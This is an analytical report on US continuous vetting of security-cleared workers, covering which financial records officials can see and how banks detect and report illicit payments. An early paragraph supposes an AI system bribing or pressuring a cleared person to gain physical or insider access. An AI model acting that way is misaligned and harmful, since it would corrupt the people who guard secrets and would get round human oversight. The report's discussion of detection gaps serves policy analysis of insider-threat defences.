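# Continuous vetting and financial monitoring as a way to catch bribed or coerced cleared workers

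## How cleared workers are checked and what replaced the periodic reinvestigation

Continuous vetting is the United States government's programme for the ongoing checking of people it already trusts with secrets or other sensitive work. Computers search criminal, financial, travel and other records for as long as a person stays in the post, and security officials follow up on the results. The programme has replaced the periodic reinvestigation, a full re-check of each person after a fixed number of years.

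Such checks exist because many physical and digital safeguards depend on a trusted person, such as someone who holds the administrator password to a closed network or can open the vault. An outsider who cannot defeat the safeguard may try to pay, pressure or persuade that person instead. The recruiter is usually a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group, but it could also be an AI system that can plan and pay but needs a human to do a physical task, or an insider's access for a digital one. Whether record checks would expose a worker who had accepted such an offer depends on the details of a long administrative process.

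### What a clearance is

A security clearance is a finding that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a given level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret). To get access, the person must also have a job that requires the information. Civil servants, soldiers and employees of private contractors can all hold a clearance. The government applies the same rules to people in posts it classes as sensitive for national security, even if they don't see classified information, and the term "cleared worker" covers them too.

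The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of the work. It is part of the Defense Department, which the current administration calls the Department of War. DCSA conducts around two million background investigations a year, according to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony to the House of Representatives from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. DCSA also makes 85 percent of the federal government's national security clearance decisions, according to its own *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

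The decision, called adjudication, follows thirteen written guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), a rule of the Director of National Intelligence that took effect in June 2017. Three of the guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference. Others cover personal conduct, criminal conduct, sexual behaviour, outside activities, alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions. Two cover the handling of protected information and the use of computer systems, and one, Guideline F, covers money. For each guideline, the directive lists facts that raise a concern and circumstances that may lessen it. The adjudicator weighs the whole person and resolves any remaining doubt in favour of national security.

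No guideline is titled "bribery", but a worker who took a recruiter's money would probably fall under several. Unexplained affluence comes under the financial guideline, a tie to a foreign paymaster under foreign influence, and lying about either under personal conduct. Adjudicators can apply these guidelines only to facts they already have. Investigators have to find those facts, and the government has rebuilt the investigation process.

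### The old cycle and why it was too slow

Under the traditional schedule, investigators re-examined Top Secret holders every five years, Secret holders every ten and Confidential holders every fifteen. The worker again filled in the Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a long security questionnaire, and investigators repeated the record checks. For Top Secret holders, they also interviewed the worker and people who knew the worker. Between reinvestigations, the government relied mostly on workers to report their own problems and on supervisors and colleagues to notice them.

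A worker who took a bribe soon after one check could therefore expect years to pass before the next, often more than the schedule called for, because investigators were behind. Government Executive (2020) reported that the backlog of investigations was at a high of 725,000 cases when the present reform began. In *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan*, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, argues for the change on the grounds that agencies can identify risk in near real time instead of once every five years.

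DCSA estimates that problematic behaviour now comes to light three years earlier on average in high-risk positions, which include Top Secret, and seven years earlier in moderate-risk positions, which include Secret, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for the first quarter of fiscal 2026. These gains are a little surprising because, if problems are equally likely to start at any point in a reinvestigation cycle, the average wait for the next round is half the cycle, or two and a half years for Top Secret and five for Secret. Late reinvestigations could explain the difference, but the council did not show how the estimate was calculated. The estimate also combines every kind of problem. An arrest or an unpaid debt almost always creates a record, but a bribe may not, so the three-year gain cannot be assumed to apply to bribery.

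### The change, from 1995 to 2026

Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in August 1995, is the legal basis for checking cleared workers. Under it, agencies applied common standards for access to classified information. To keep that access, workers had to agree to be reinvestigated and to let the government see certain financial records.

The idea of checking people between investigations came later, though it predates the present reform. *State of the Security Clearance Process* (2025), a history by the trade publication ClearanceJobs, cites a December 2008 progress report in which a federal reform team listed "continuous evaluation" among the changes it had begun or planned for the following 18 months. Continuous evaluation took closer to ten years. On 17 January 2017, President Obama amended the earlier orders with Executive Order 13764. *Executive Order 13764 (2017)*,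 by the law firm Compass Rose Legal Group, lists continuous evaluation and better technology among the order's points of emphasis. A year later the Director of National Intelligence issued SEAD 6, which contained instructions for agencies on running automated checks on cleared workers between their investigations. At this stage the checks were an addition to the reinvestigation, and no binding rule yet provided for them to replace it.

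That came with Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that the Performance Accountability Council started in March 2018. The council consists of four senior officials, from the White House budget office, the intelligence community, OPM and the Defense Department, and it answers to the President for personnel vetting across the executive branch. The first phase of the reform dealt with the backlog, according to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025). The second, larger aim was to end periodic reinvestigations.

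One obstacle was that agencies were still legally required to reinvestigate workers. In a February 2020 memorandum, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) released in redacted form the following year, ODNI and OPM determined that continuous vetting at Tiers 3 and 5, the investigations for Secret and Top Secret clearances, was "consistent with the requirement" for reinvestigation. An agency could now enrol a worker in continuous vetting without reinvestigating them by the old due date. The accompanying fact sheet, *Transforming Federal Personnel Vetting*, called for agencies to prepare budgets, staff and computer systems for the switch while still meeting that year's continuous evaluation targets.

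Garry Reid, then the Defense Department's director for defense intelligence, likened the future system to a "periodic reinvestigation a day", according to Federal News Network's *Continuous evaluation enrollment will more than double in 2020, DoD says*. The comparison is fair for the record checks, but it leaves out the interviews, which can turn up things a daily database search would miss, such as a neighbour's having noticed a new boat.

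The Defense Department had moved about four million employees and contractors into continuous vetting by late 2021, according to Federal News Network's *‘Still work to be done’ on security clearance reform efforts*. The formal requirement for periodic reinvestigation lasted longer for contractors. DCSA removed it in guidance of 22 April 2026, *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria*, which DCSA (2026) announced to industry on 19 May. Cleared contractor staff must instead submit a new questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level. Secret holders therefore fill in the form twice as often as they did under the ten-year cycle. DCSA reasons that current personal details make the automated checks more accurate and make people easier to find when an investigator needs them.

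At the end of June 2026 DCSA stopped offering the periodic reinvestigation to the agencies it serves, with a few limited exceptions. Agencies had scheduled 7,716 reinvestigations in the second quarter of fiscal 2025 (January to March 2025) but only 73 in the third quarter of fiscal 2026 (April to June 2026), according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for the latter quarter. DCSA is still working through those already ordered. Agencies have also been using the old format to investigate serious issues found through continuous vetting, until new investigation products are ready.

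### How continuous vetting runs

Continuous evaluation is the automated record check alone, which is one part of continuous vetting, though officials do not always distinguish the two. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* defines continuous vetting as a combination of automated record checks, agency-specific information, and investigative steps triggered by a date or an event. A disciplinary finding at work would be agency-specific information, and the questionnaire due every five years is a step triggered by a date.

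Continuous vetting begins with enrolment. The worker completes the SF-86 or its successor, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, and signs releases. According to a question-and-answer document from ODNI (2020), signing the form authorises the initial investigation, reinvestigations and continuous evaluation, so the worker does not have to consent to each search. Personal details from the form then go into the system, which uses them to match records to the right person.

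The searches that follow draw on seven kinds of source: terrorism records, criminal records, foreign travel, credit, suspicious financial activity, public records from commercial suppliers, and the person's own history of clearance eligibility. Two of these directly concern money. Credit data show debts and whether the person pays them, while the suspicious-activity category draws on reports that banks and similar firms have made to the Treasury. Neither gives the government a view of the worker's bank account. As ODNI described them in 2020, these automated checks do not include social media, although investigators may look at public posts during a background investigation.

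When a search returns something of concern, the system generates an alert. DCSA staff separate alerts with new information from those that repeat what the worker or someone else has already reported. The new ones are "actionable", which means only that someone should look further. For staff in public trust posts, OPM has told agencies to resolve alerts in much the same way as adverse information from a reinvestigation, with a wider investigation where the standards call for it. The case may then go to an adjudicator, who applies the guidelines. So the reform has changed how the government learns of a problem much more than how officials respond to it.

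Agencies do not yet routinely recognise one another's enrolments, which is a problem for workers who move between employers. A worker enrolled through an intelligence agency may not appear in the system that contractors' security officers use. DCSA's guidance in that case is to submit a new questionnaire. DCSA also does not yet give firms a list of workers whose five-year updates are due, so security officers have to work this out from another report.

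### The three maturity states

The government is introducing continuous vetting in stages, called states 1.25, 1.5 and 2.0. State 1.25 was a narrower set of checks that let agencies start early. State 1.5 is more comprehensive and, according to a DCSA announcement about enrolling clearance holders, continuously checks the seven kinds of source. In state 2.0, a full suite of automated checks is to run through a new computer system, the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS). When DCSA described this state, it said continuous vetting would then "fully replace" reinvestigations.

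The reinvestigation product instead ended in June 2026, while cleared workers were still in state 1.5. The council expects to move them to 2.0 in fiscal 2028, between October 2027 and September 2028. For somewhere between fifteen months and a little over two years, the country will have neither the old full re-check nor the finished version of its replacement. The main loss is the interviews of Top Secret holders, which now happen only if an alert or some other event triggers them. Otherwise the gap arguably does little harm, because the old re-check was slow and thin, particularly for Secret holders, and state 1.5 already covers all seven kinds of source.

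### Where the rollout stands

In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, the latest with available figures, 78 percent of the vetted workforce was in continuous vetting, up from 74 percent a quarter earlier. The Performance Accountability Council charts the number enrolled at between 4.4 and 5 million, which would put the vetted workforce at around six million. ExecutiveGov reported in September 2026 that about 948,000 of those enrolled work for contractors.

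Most of the 22 percent not yet enrolled do not hold clearances. The council treats enrolment of the national security population as complete. The gap is in "non-sensitive public trust" posts, where abuse could damage confidence in the government without harming national security, and in low-risk posts, which agencies have yet to start enrolling. Public trust enrolment was due to finish in September 2025. It stalled at 35 percent in early 2026, when several large agencies fell behind, and reached 54 percent by June. Some of the next rise may come from a smaller total rather than new enrolments, because agencies are revising their headcounts after federal workforce cuts and the council expects the total to shrink. The target for enrolling the full population is now September 2028.

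The Performance Accountability Council grades itself on four goals. It rated "Optimize Risk Management", the goal that covers continuous vetting, "Poor", the second-lowest of five grades, which means the goal is well short of its targets or milestones. The council lowered the grade from "Fair" in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for the second quarter, where it blamed slow adoption. A quarter later it blamed delays in improving continuous vetting itself. Those delays are more serious for detecting bribery because they affect people who already hold clearances.

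Much of the delay comes from NBIS. The Defense Department began the system in 2016, after intruders had compromised OPM's vetting files on more than 22 million people, and expected to finish it in 2019. It missed that date and a later one at the end of fiscal 2023, and DCSA stopped work in early 2024 to plan again. According to Czyz, NBIS and the older systems had cost $2.4 billion through fiscal 2024 and would cost another $2.2 billion by fiscal 2031. The revised plan is to modernise the old systems instead of building everything new, and to complete development by the end of fiscal 2027.

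GAO judged the new cost estimate reliable but not the schedule. The programme had not worked out its critical path, the chain of tasks in which any slip delays the whole, and had not analysed the risks to its dates. Officials answered that a fixed critical path does not suit the way they develop software. They may be right about the method, but by January 2026 at least 46 percent of the NBIS-related milestones in the reform plan had slipped since the previous April, and the end of the reform had moved from fiscal 2026 to fiscal 2028. Given these delays, it would be unwise to plan on state 2.0 arriving by then. A third of the agencies that GAO surveyed reported that NBIS delays had disrupted their continuous vetting. Meanwhile, the old systems cover more people than in 2023 and produce several times as many alerts.

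GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) reported significant reliability problems in clearance data. By the council's own summary, 86 percent of the agency figures on processing times were inaccurate, a third of them by more than 20 percent. The audit covered measures other than enrolment, but it is still a reason to treat the official 78 percent enrolment figure as approximate.

### The detection chain

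Enrolment tells us that a worker is under observation. It does not tell us that a payment to that worker would come to light, because for that six things have to happen in order:

1. **Record made.** The payment, or something the worker does with it, leaves a trace in some system. It might be a bank transfer, a debt that suddenly disappears, or a house purchase.
2. **Record held.** Some institution keeps the trace, in a form that leads back to the worker, for long enough to be of use.
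3. **Record lawfully available.** The vetting programme has a legal right to see the record. A bank may hold a perfectly clear entry that no vetting official may look at without further legal steps.
4. **Alert raised.** The record reaches the automated checks and meets one of their criteria. Lawful income and a bribe can look the same in a database.
5. **Alert reviewed.** A person examines the alert, connects it to the right worker and sees that it needs an explanation. DCSA has had difficulty even contacting some of the people whose records generate alerts, as ExecutiveGov reported.
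6. **Action taken in time.** Someone restricts the worker's access, or opens an investigation, before the worker has done what the recruiter paid for.

The last step, acting on a known concern, can fail even when the others succeed. *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns* (Newhouse, 2026) reports on an inspector general's finding about Department of Homeland Security staff. The department disputes the finding and denies that these employees held national security positions for years without proper vetting. Officials already knew about the concerns, and the dispute was over how they responded.

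Since every step has to succeed, the chance of catching a payment through a given record is the product of six probabilities, each of them conditional on the steps before it:

P(caught) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

With made-up values, six steps that each work 90 percent of the time together catch about 53 percent of payments, and six that each work 80 percent of the time catch about 26 percent. The overall catch rate can also never exceed the success rate of the least reliable step. If only one payment in ten leaves a usable record, even flawless review of alerts catches at most one in ten, and spending money on faster review helps very little.

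A worker who leaves more than one trace is more likely to be caught. If three independent traces each had a 26 percent chance of leading to the worker, the chance that at least one would do so is about 60 percent. The true figure would be lower because the traces are not independent: the same reviewers handle them all and the same agency has to act. A colleague's report or a counterintelligence lead can also expose the worker without any financial record. Such a tip skips the first four steps, but somebody still has to review it and act in time.

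## Which financial records the government may lawfully see

The third step in the detection chain is whether vetting staff may lawfully see a record of the payment, which depends on the kind of record. Credit reports are part of the automated checks. To get bank statements, an official must usually have a reason to look at the particular worker and must then send the bank a formal request. A separate confidentiality law covers tax returns. Vetting staff therefore least often see the records that are most likely to show a bribe.

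### The worker's consent and the automated checks

*Executive Order 12968* (1995) requires workers, including soldiers and contractors, to give written consent for investigators to see relevant records at banks and other financial institutions, consumer reports (the legal term for credit reports and similar files) and commercial records of foreign travel. The consent lasts as long as the worker has access to classified information, and for three years afterwards. The order followed an October 1994 law, now section 3161 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, in which Congress told the President to require such consent.

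The consent sounds broader than it is. Under the order, officials may rely on it to request records in only three situations:

- There are reasonable grounds, based on credible information, to believe that the worker is or may be passing classified information to a foreign power.
- The employing agency has credible information that the worker has taken on excessive debt, or has become affluent in a way that other information cannot explain.
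- Classified information has reached a foreign power, and the worker had the capability and opportunity to disclose it.

So a signature does not open a worker's bank account to routine inspection.

Section 11001 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Enhanced personnel security programs*, requires agencies to run automated checks on cleared workers. It dates from the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal 2016. Agencies must check each worker's records at least twice every five years, at random or irregular times, unless they already check more often. Continuous vetting goes well beyond that minimum. The section lists government databases, public and commercial data, credit bureaus and social media as sources, and the results may include information about a person's finances and creditworthiness. Banks are not on the list, although the Director of National Intelligence can add sources. The section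 is best read as an instruction to check people regularly, and agencies still need a lawful way to obtain each kind of record.

### Credit reports

Three companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, hold the main credit files on Americans. The Fair Credit Reporting Act restricts who may obtain a credit report, but workers give vetting staff permission by signing releases with their security questionnaire. The three situations in the executive order do not limit these checks, because the order leaves agencies' other powers under the Act intact. The Congressional Research Service also lists two sections of the Act that cover disclosures to the FBI for counterintelligence and to government agencies for counterterrorism.

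Credit data arrive automatically, according to ODNI's (2021) notice about its own checking system. For investigations, the government uses a report that merges data from the three credit bureaus and includes public records such as bankruptcies and court judgments, according to a clearance lawyer in ClearanceJobs' *How Much Does the Government Actually Know About My Finances?*. Merging helps because a lender may report a debt to only two of the three bureaus.

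The main weakness of a credit report is that it shows borrowing, not salary, deposits, savings or purchases. It will show that a worker has fallen behind on a mortgage, but it may not change at all if the same worker receives $50,000 from a recruiter. If the worker uses that money to pay off a loan, the report will show the lower balance but not where the money came from. Credit data are therefore better for identifying workers whom a recruiter might easily tempt than workers who have already taken the money.

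### Bank account records

A bank statement would show a deposited bribe. But the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 (12 U.S.C. § 3402) bars federal authorities from obtaining a customer's records from a bank without the customer's authorisation or some form of legal process, apart from listed exceptions.

An ordinary authorisation under the Act is a poor basis for monitoring. According to the U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of financial records*, it lasts at most three months, and the customer can revoke it at any time before the bank discloses the records. It must also identify the records, the purpose and the agency that will receive them. A worker would have to sign at least 120 authorisations for an agency to monitor an account throughout a thirty-year career.

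Legal process has drawbacks too. An administrative subpoena would warn a worker under suspicion, because the agency must send the customer a copy and then wait ten days, or fourteen if it mails the copy, so that the customer can object in court. A search warrant allows more secrecy, but investigators must first persuade a judge to issue it. The agency then has up to 90 days to notify the customer, which a court can extend to 180. The U.S. Code's *Special procedures* exempts requests from agencies with foreign counterintelligence duties from most of the Act, which helps once a case becomes a counterintelligence matter.

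Congress wrote a separate power for people with access to classified information. Under the U.S. Code's *Requests by authorized investigative agencies*, section 3162 of Title 50, an investigative agency can request financial records and credit reports when one of the same three situations applies. The process has several steps:

1. A senior official, no lower in rank than an assistant secretary or assistant director, certifies in writing that the inquiry is authorised and that the worker has already agreed to open these records.
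2. The agency sends the bank the certification, a copy of the worker's consent and a description of the records it wants.
3. The bank has 30 days to make the records available.
4. The agency may forbid the bank to tell the customer, if it certifies that disclosure could endanger national security, an investigation, diplomatic relations or someone's safety. The bank can challenge the request or the secrecy order in court.

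The bank must comply despite any other law except the confidentiality rule for tax returns, so the three-month limit on an ordinary authorisation does not prevent disclosure. The agency may pass the records to the worker's employer, to the Justice Department for law enforcement or counterintelligence, and to other agencies if the information is clearly relevant to their responsibilities.

Section 3162 gives an agency a strong power, but one it can use only late in a case. To rely on unexplained affluence, the agency must already have credible information that the worker is living beyond known means, and the clearest evidence of that is often in the bank records it wants. The first hint has to come from elsewhere, such as a colleague who noticed a new car. Section 3162 can therefore confirm a suspicion of bribery but will rarely raise one, so the detection chain tends to fail at its third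 step.

### Reports that banks file with the Treasury

The Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to send some information to the government without a request, by filing reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. The most important for vetting are the suspicious activity report (SAR), which a bank files when it finds a transaction suspicious, and the currency transaction report (CTR). According to GAO, the CTR covers cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day and includes the name, address and taxpayer number of the person who made them. The National Archives' *CUI Category*, a guide to handling sensitive government information, lists other reports under the same Act, on money that people carry across the border, large cash payments to businesses and foreign bank accounts.

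Executive Order 12968 lets agencies ask the Treasury to search these databases as part of any investigation of a worker. An agency may investigate at any time while the worker has access. It does not need prior evidence of debt or affluence. This makes FinCEN's database the only routine source of information about what passes through a worker's bank account. The Treasury decides who may search it and for what purpose.

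The checks appear to run automatically. Suspicious financial activity is one of the seven sources that continuous vetting searches, and ClearanceJobs Blog's *Unreported Income or Large Transfers Raise Flags for Clearance Holders* lists a FinCEN check among those run continuously on enrolled workers. FinCEN advises users to search its database with specific details such as a Social Security number. Such a search should find reports that identify the worker but could miss one that names only the payer.

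Vetting staff see only what financial institutions report, so detection depends on how often banks notice and report illicit payments. According to ClearanceJobs, everyday card purchases and payments through apps such as Venmo do not reach security officials unless an institution flags them. The law also requires officials to keep suspicious activity reports (SARs) confidential and to follow FinCEN's guidelines before sharing them. A security officer who wants to question a worker about a suspicious transfer may therefore have to do so without revealing that a report exists.

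### Tax returns

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has more information about Americans' lawful income than any other agency, but section 6103 of the tax code makes tax returns confidential. Section 3162 overrides other laws but expressly exempts section 6103, so a worker's consent to the release of bank and credit records does not cover tax returns. To see those, vetting staff need a route that section 6103 allows, such as separate consent from the taxpayer. Section 6103 also protects what payment apps and crypto brokers report to the IRS about their customers.

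This loss is limited, because few people declare a bribe and a tax return would seldom show the payment. The return would still give investigators a baseline. To judge whether a worker's household could afford a new house, an investigator needs to know its income, and a joint return would include a spouse's income as well as the worker's salary. Without the return, the investigator has to ask the worker or piece the answer together from other records.

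An ODNI records notice lists "tax information" among the commercial public records that vetting systems search. Tax returns are confidential, so this presumably means public filings such as tax liens, which show that someone owes tax but not what they earned.

### Court and property records

Courts keep records of lawsuits, judgments and bankruptcies, and local offices keep records of property sales. Most of these records are public. Commercial firms collect them into databases, which the automated checks can search without contacting the court or county each time.

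Property records could fill part of the gap that credit reports leave. A house bought without a mortgage creates no new loan for a credit bureau to list, but the change of ownership normally appears in local land records. It is less clear whether vetting systems check those records. ODNI's examples of commercial public records are civil, criminal and tax information, and do not include deeds. Even a system that checked land records would miss assets in someone else's name, property abroad and most spending that involves no public filing, such as holidays or school fees.

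### Financial disclosure forms

Executive Order 12968 requires workers in the most sensitive posts to file a financial disclosure report covering themselves, their spouse and their dependent children. The standard form is Standard Form 714 (SF-714). Agencies must designate the posts whose holders regularly need access to information that would reveal the identities of covert agents, intelligence collection systems, details of codes and code-making equipment, especially sensitive nuclear weapons designs or particularly sensitive special access programmes.

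The form covers matters that a credit report does not, and the agency can ask about them without suspecting the worker. But a worker who has taken a bribe can leave it out, and the agency cannot use section 3162 to check the answers against bank records unless one of the three situations applies. Still, the form forces a corrupt worker either to disclose the money or to make a false statement that investigators can use later.

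Timing is also a problem. The order's original text ties the report to background investigations and reinvestigations, and requires annual filing only from workers whom the agency head selects. Now that periodic reinvestigations have ended, a worker the agency head has not selected may have no fixed date for the next report unless the agency sets one.

The table compares the main types of record.

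| Record | Who holds it | How vetting staff may obtain it | Automatic or on request | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit report | Equifax, Experian and TransUnion | Worker's release, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act | Automatic | Income, deposits, savings and everyday spending |
| Bank account records | Banks and other financial institutions | Section 3162 request; otherwise a short-term consent, subpoena, warrant or counterintelligence request | On request | Accounts in other people's names |
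| SAR | FinCEN | Search under Executive Order 12968, on the Treasury's terms | Automatic | Transactions that no institution reported as suspicious |
| CTR | FinCEN | Same as for SARs | Automatic | Payments that do not involve large amounts of cash |
| Tax return | IRS | Only as section 6103 allows, for example with the taxpayer's consent | On request | Income that the taxpayer did not declare |
| Court and property records | Courts, local offices and commercial data firms | Open to the public | Automatic for court records; unclear for property | Assets in other names or abroad, and spending with no public filing |
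| Financial disclosure form (SF-714) | The worker's agency | Condition of access in designated posts, under Executive Order 12968 | The worker files it, annually in some posts | Anything the worker leaves out; workers in other posts do not file |

### Whose records fall outside

All of these routes reach records through the worker, who can't consent on behalf of anyone else. Section 3162 applies only to records about a current or former employee who gave consent, and that consent expires three years after access ends. Section 3401 of Title 12 of the U.S. Code defines a bank's customer by reference to an account in that person's own name.

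Routine checks don't cover a spouse's separate account, but a joint account or loan may come up because it carries the worker's name. Only the financial disclosure form asks about a spouse and dependent children, and only workers in designated posts fill it in. Neither the checks nor the form covers parents, siblings, adult children or friends. They also don't cover a company unless an ownership register or some other source links it to the worker. In 2024, ODNI extended its continuous evaluation records to more people who work for the government, but not to their families.

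Investigators can still pursue a relative or a company with the ordinary tools of a criminal or counterintelligence case. But they first need a reason to open a case, and the automated checks are unlikely to provide one if the money never appears in a record in the worker's name.

### The dispute over wider access

Many intelligence officials and legislators have wanted vetting systems to draw on more data. In November 2013, a few months after Edward Snowden leaked National Security Agency documents, the House intelligence committee called for agencies to use all available transactional records and social media to judge whether workers should keep their access. The Federation of American Scientists' *HPSCI Seeks "Continuous Evaluation" of Security-Cleared Employees* quotes the committee's argument that such data could reveal warning signs that a reinvestigation every five years would miss.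 The committee's examples included financial disclosures, credit databases and commercial marketing data.

Braun (2014), in *U.S. intelligence officials to monitor federal employees with security clearances*, reported that James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, wanted to monitor workers' behaviour on and off the job. His predecessor Mike McConnell gave the example of an official on a mid-level government salary who drives a Jaguar. John Walker, Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen all sold secrets to Moscow, and intelligence veterans argued that electronic monitoring might have exposed them much earlier.

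In the case of McConnell's Jaguar, a credit report would show a loan only if the official had borrowed to buy the car. The agency knows his salary, but it may not know that his wife is a surgeon or that an aunt left him money. To tell a bribe from an inheritance, somebody would need to see his deposits and ask where they came from, and present law allows that kind of access only after suspicion has arisen.

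Privacy advocates and unions object to the spread of personal information. David Borer, general counsel of the American Federation of Government Employees, told Braun that monitoring would put private data in the hands of more people inside and outside government. Credit bureaus and other suppliers would also learn whom the government was checking, which is a security problem because a list of cleared workers would be valuable to a recruiter. Lee Tien of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, warned that constant monitoring could discourage workers from lawful speech and political activity, and that inaccurate records could put innocent people under scrutiny. Officials answered that audits, encryption and internal rules would limit abuse.

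Tien's point about errors is strongest for SARs. Workers can order their own credit reports and dispute mistakes, but they have no right to see a SAR, and the Privacy Act's access provisions do not apply to the database that holds it. ODNI's *Privacy Act of 1974* (2019) also exempts the agency's continuous evaluation system from requirements of the Act. The system's design offers some protection because, according to ODNI, it keeps the records it retrieves only until it delivers them to the worker's agency, but this does not help a worker correct a bank's mistake.

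Some in Congress want less government access to financial data in general. The House Judiciary Committee's *Financial Surveillance in the United States* (2024) accused federal law enforcement of gaining "virtually unchecked access to private financial data" and the FBI of manipulating the SAR process. This complaint applies much less to people who agreed to checks as a condition of their job. But if Congress responded by cutting back SARs, the automated checks would lose much of their only routine source of information about bank activity.

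Luckey, Stebbins and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, suggested in *Assessing Continuous Evaluation Approaches for Insider Threats* (2019) that automated checks may be less invasive than the old investigations. The checks use much the same data, only more often, and investigators can save closer scrutiny for people with a possible problem. This is a reasonable defence of the current checks, though the researchers left open questions about privacy, data security and other uses of the information. The same reasoning would not justify continuous access to bank accounts, because that would be a new kind of data.

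The case for wider access is much stronger for workers in the most sensitive posts than for their relatives and friends. A worker who dislikes the terms can turn down a clearance, though doing so can hurt their career, but relatives and friends never agreed to any terms. Agencies could start by checking a sample of SF-714 financial disclosure forms against bank statements. The added intrusion would be modest, because these workers have already told the government what the statements should show. This may not require a new law, because a three-month authorisation under the Right to Financial Privacy Act is long enough for a single check, though too short for monitoring a whole career.

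## How well banks detect and report illicit payments

Vetting staff depend on bank reports to learn what passes through a worker's account, so the automated checks will usually miss a bribe that the bank misses. Banks are also a useful benchmark for continuous vetting in general. They have spent decades searching the accounts of huge numbers of ordinary customers for a few illicit payments, and researchers have measured the results in more detail than for any clearance system.

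### From payment to report

A bank must file a SAR on transactions that total $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect one of three things, according to GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). The money may come from crime, the customer may be trying to evade the reporting rules, or the transaction may have no apparent lawful purpose or be out of character for the customer, with no reasonable explanation. A bribe would often have to qualify as out of character, because the bank seldom knows what a payment was for. The process runs as follows:

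1. When a customer opens an account, the bank records their name, date of birth, address and identification number, and finds out what the account is for. It uses this to build a risk profile.
2. The bank compares the customer's transactions with what it expects. Larger banks use monitoring software for this, while smaller ones rely more on staff who watch customers and read daily logs.
3. A transaction that breaks a rule or departs from the expected pattern produces an alert.
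4. An analyst reviews the alert. Most alerts end here, and the rest become investigations, in which the analyst goes through more records and may contact the customer.
5. If the bank finds no innocent explanation, it files a SAR with a written account of what it saw.
6. FinCEN stores the report in its database. Authorised agencies search the database online, and some download copies into their own systems.
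7. An investigator finds the report, either by searching for a name or by looking through recent filings for possible new cases. Teams from several agencies do the second kind of search in all 94 federal judicial districts.

This kind of monitoring should work fairly well for cleared workers. Most live on a regular salary, so a bank can predict their deposits more easily than a restaurant owner's.

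Banks must file a currency transaction report (CTR) on any cash total above the daily threshold, however innocent it looks, so filing involves almost no judgement. Vetting staff can learn from a CTR that cash moved, but not whether anyone found it suspicious. If someone handles cash for another person, the report identifies both. The eleven banks in GAO's study took about 19 minutes on average to research and file a CTR, while nine of them took two hours or more for a suspicious activity report (SAR).

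### How much banks report

About 335,000 institutions and other filers send reports under the Bank Secrecy Act, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025*. In that fiscal year, which ended in September 2025, they filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) and 21.5 million currency transaction reports (CTRs), up from 4.3 million and 20.6 million three years earlier. Banks and credit unions filed 2.8 million of the 2025 SARs, and money services businesses, such as money transmitters and cheque cashers, filed 1.26 million.

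Filers marked 2 million SARs as money laundering, 1.8 million as fraud and 1.25 million as structuring, the crime of splitting up cash transactions to avoid a CTR. The most common label was "other suspicious activity", at 3.2 million (a report can carry several labels). So a vetting official who finds a SAR on a worker may learn little from its category and will have to read the bank's written description of the activity.

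Agencies search SARs electronically because 13,000 new ones arrive each day, too many to read closely. They ran more than 63.9 million searches of Bank Secrecy Act data in fiscal 2025, and federal agencies with the data in their own systems ran 96 percent of them.

### From alerts to investigations

The most detailed figures on what happens between alert and investigation are from 2017. For *Getting to Effectiveness*, the Bank Policy Institute, an association of large American banks, surveyed 19 of its members about their work that year. The banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs). Some banks also recorded whether law enforcement followed up with questions. At those banks, it did so for a median of 4 percent of SARs and an average of 0.44 percent of currency transaction reports (CTRs).

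GAO's figures for 2018 include a much smaller bank, with assets of $501 million to $600 million. The table compares the two. The last row is only a rough estimate because it applies the 4 percent median to both columns.

| Stage | 19 large banks, 2017 | One community bank, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | 16 million | 7,000 |
| Investigations opened | No figure | 60 |
| SARs filed | 640,000 (4% of alerts) | 9 (0.13% of alerts) |
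| SARs followed up by law enforcement | 25,600 (0.16% of alerts) | 0.4 (0.005% of alerts) |

At the large banks, one alert in 625 led to a question from an investigator. At the community bank's rate of filing, analysts would review alerts for almost three years before one led to such a question. The large banks turned alerts into SARs about thirty times as often, probably more because of how each bank sets its monitoring than because of how honest its customers are. A bank can raise this rate by setting its rules to flag fewer transactions, but it may then miss more crime. A low yield per alert is therefore weak evidence of a bad system, in continuous vetting as well as in banking.

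The 4 percent also understates how much agencies use SARs, because an investigator can read one without contacting the bank. By December 2019 law enforcement had reviewed at least 60 percent of all SARs, by FinCEN's count, and the FBI told GAO that it searched every report electronically. But a review may be only a glance at a search result. The true share of SARs that help a case must lie between these figures, and the data to narrow the range don't exist. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that agencies largely do not record how they use the reports or how the reports affect cases.

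From 2014 to 2023, law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to open only about 5.4 percent of the currency transaction reports (CTRs) filed in that period, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). The study did not cover intelligence agencies' use of CTRs, so it cannot show how useful the reports are for vetting.

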